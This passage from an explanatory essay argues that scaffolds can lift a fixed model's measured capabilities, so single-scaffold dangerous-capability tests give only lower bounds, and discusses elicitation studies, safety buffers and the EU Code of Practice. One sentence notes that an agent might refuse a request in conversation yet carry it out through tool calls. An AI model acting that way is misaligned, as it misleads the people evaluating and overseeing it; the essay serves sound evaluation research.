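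People have had writing for only about 5,000 years, too short a time for the brain to have evolved much in response. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe writing as an addition to the human repertoire that lets people draw on others' history as well as their own. Zhou and colleagues compare the software around a model to a shopping list, which replaces the task of recalling items with the easier one of recognising them, without enlarging anyone's memory. Likewise, a scaffold can change the task a model faces while the model stays the same.

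A literate person gets these benefits as soon as someone hands them a pencil, and loses some of them when the pencil is gone, about as fast as swapping a scaffold. But this quick gain depends on having learned to read and write, which takes years and changes how the brain processes print and speech. A model's quick gain from a new tool description likewise depends on earlier, slower learning.

Chimpanzees that have learned symbols show a similar pattern. In an experiment that Boysen and Berntson published in 1995, a chimpanzee chose between two amounts of sweets and received the amount it had not chosen. Two chimpanzees that had already learned to count with Arabic numerals failed to learn to choose the smaller amount. They did much better when the researchers replaced the sweets with numerals, but went back to choosing the larger amount when the sweets returned.

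Like a scaffold, the numerals had an immediate effect, which disappeared when the researchers took them away. The numerals probably helped by removing the sight of the food, which the chimpanzees found hard to resist. But they could help only because the chimpanzees had already learned what the numerals meant.

Other symbol training has effects that continue after the symbols are removed. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can match a pair of identical objects to another pair whose objects are identical to each other, with no tokens present. Such training is closer to training a model further, which changes its weights and remains useful in a new scaffold.

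These cases are good evidence that outside support can quickly carry a creature across a capability threshold if it has the right skills. They do not show that support can turn a non-agent into an agent, because the chimpanzees wanted sweets before they learned numerals, and Otto and literate people were already agents. Copying is also a bigger difference between chimpanzees and models than speed, since each chimpanzee has to learn numerals for itself, while engineers can copy a trained model and a working scaffold together.

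### What a test with one scaffold shows

If a scaffold can carry a system across a capability threshold, a model that fails a test with one scaffold might pass it with another. The test therefore gives a lower bound on what people could achieve with the model, apart from chance variation. In the 100-step example, an evaluator without a repair loop would find that the model succeeded 13% of the time and might conclude that it could not do a dangerous task reliably. Someone who added the loop would succeed 67% of the time with the same model.

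The lower bound applies to ability, not to how safely a system behaves. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against inferring an agent's behaviour from a bare model's answers about imaginary situations. An agent might refuse a request in conversation and then carry it out through a series of tool calls, or the reverse. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

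*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated the gains from better software using a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute a model would need to perform as well without the improvement. Most of the improvements examined had a gain of more than five on particular tests, and some had a gain of more than 20.

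Many of those improvements involved further training, so the model was not fixed. Others left the weights unchanged. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt improved results on one set of language tests as much as using more than 26 times the compute. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning was equivalent to using more than nine times the compute on many tests. An agent scaffold was equivalent to using more than ten times the compute on a programming test, but it made the model about 80 times as expensive to run. Davidson and colleagues took these estimates from other papers and had little confidence in any single one. The models are also long out of date, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

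More recent work still finds incomplete elicitation, the failure to bring out everything a model can do. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 56% of the time with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold, but Opus had the largest gap between scaffolds of any model on these tasks, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

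The 28-point gap for Opus should be treated with some caution because it leaves out runs affected by a technical fault at the provider, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct agent also had different tools, so the result does not isolate the effect of planning and rating. Starace turned off the models' private reasoning too, which may have made a separate planner more useful than usual.

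*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that new guidance and control logic could help a fixed model without giving it new facts about the task or new general-purpose tools. This suggests that an agent can have the information and tools it needs and still fail to use them reliably. An evaluator therefore cannot rule out under-elicitation just by checking that the agent had the necessary tools.

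Starace also describes related work. METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, because better elicitation can make a large difference. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 4,766 papers and found that evaluations typically lagged well behind the best performance available at the time. But in a study of six leading models, Gringras found that scaffolds had only small effects on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. A large gap in ability therefore need not bring an equally large gap in behaviour.

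The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, already takes some of this into account. It commits developers of the most capable models to state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include scaffolds and tools. Their tests should elicit at least as much from a model as the people likely to misuse it could, and should at least match the scaffolds and tools it is likely to have in normal use. The code also calls for safety margins in case the tests fail to bring out a model's full capabilities.

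Even if evaluators match today's scaffolds, their tests do not cover the ones people build after a model's release. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level of capability considered dangerous. Choosing the size of the buffer is hard. In the 100-step example, a buffer of 20 points below a danger level of 50% would miss the model that scored 13%, although a repair loop would raise its score to 67%. The same loop would leave the weaker model at 2%. Instead of subtracting a fixed number of points from the danger level, evaluators would do better to estimate a model's error rate at each step and calculate how much a better scaffold could raise its score.
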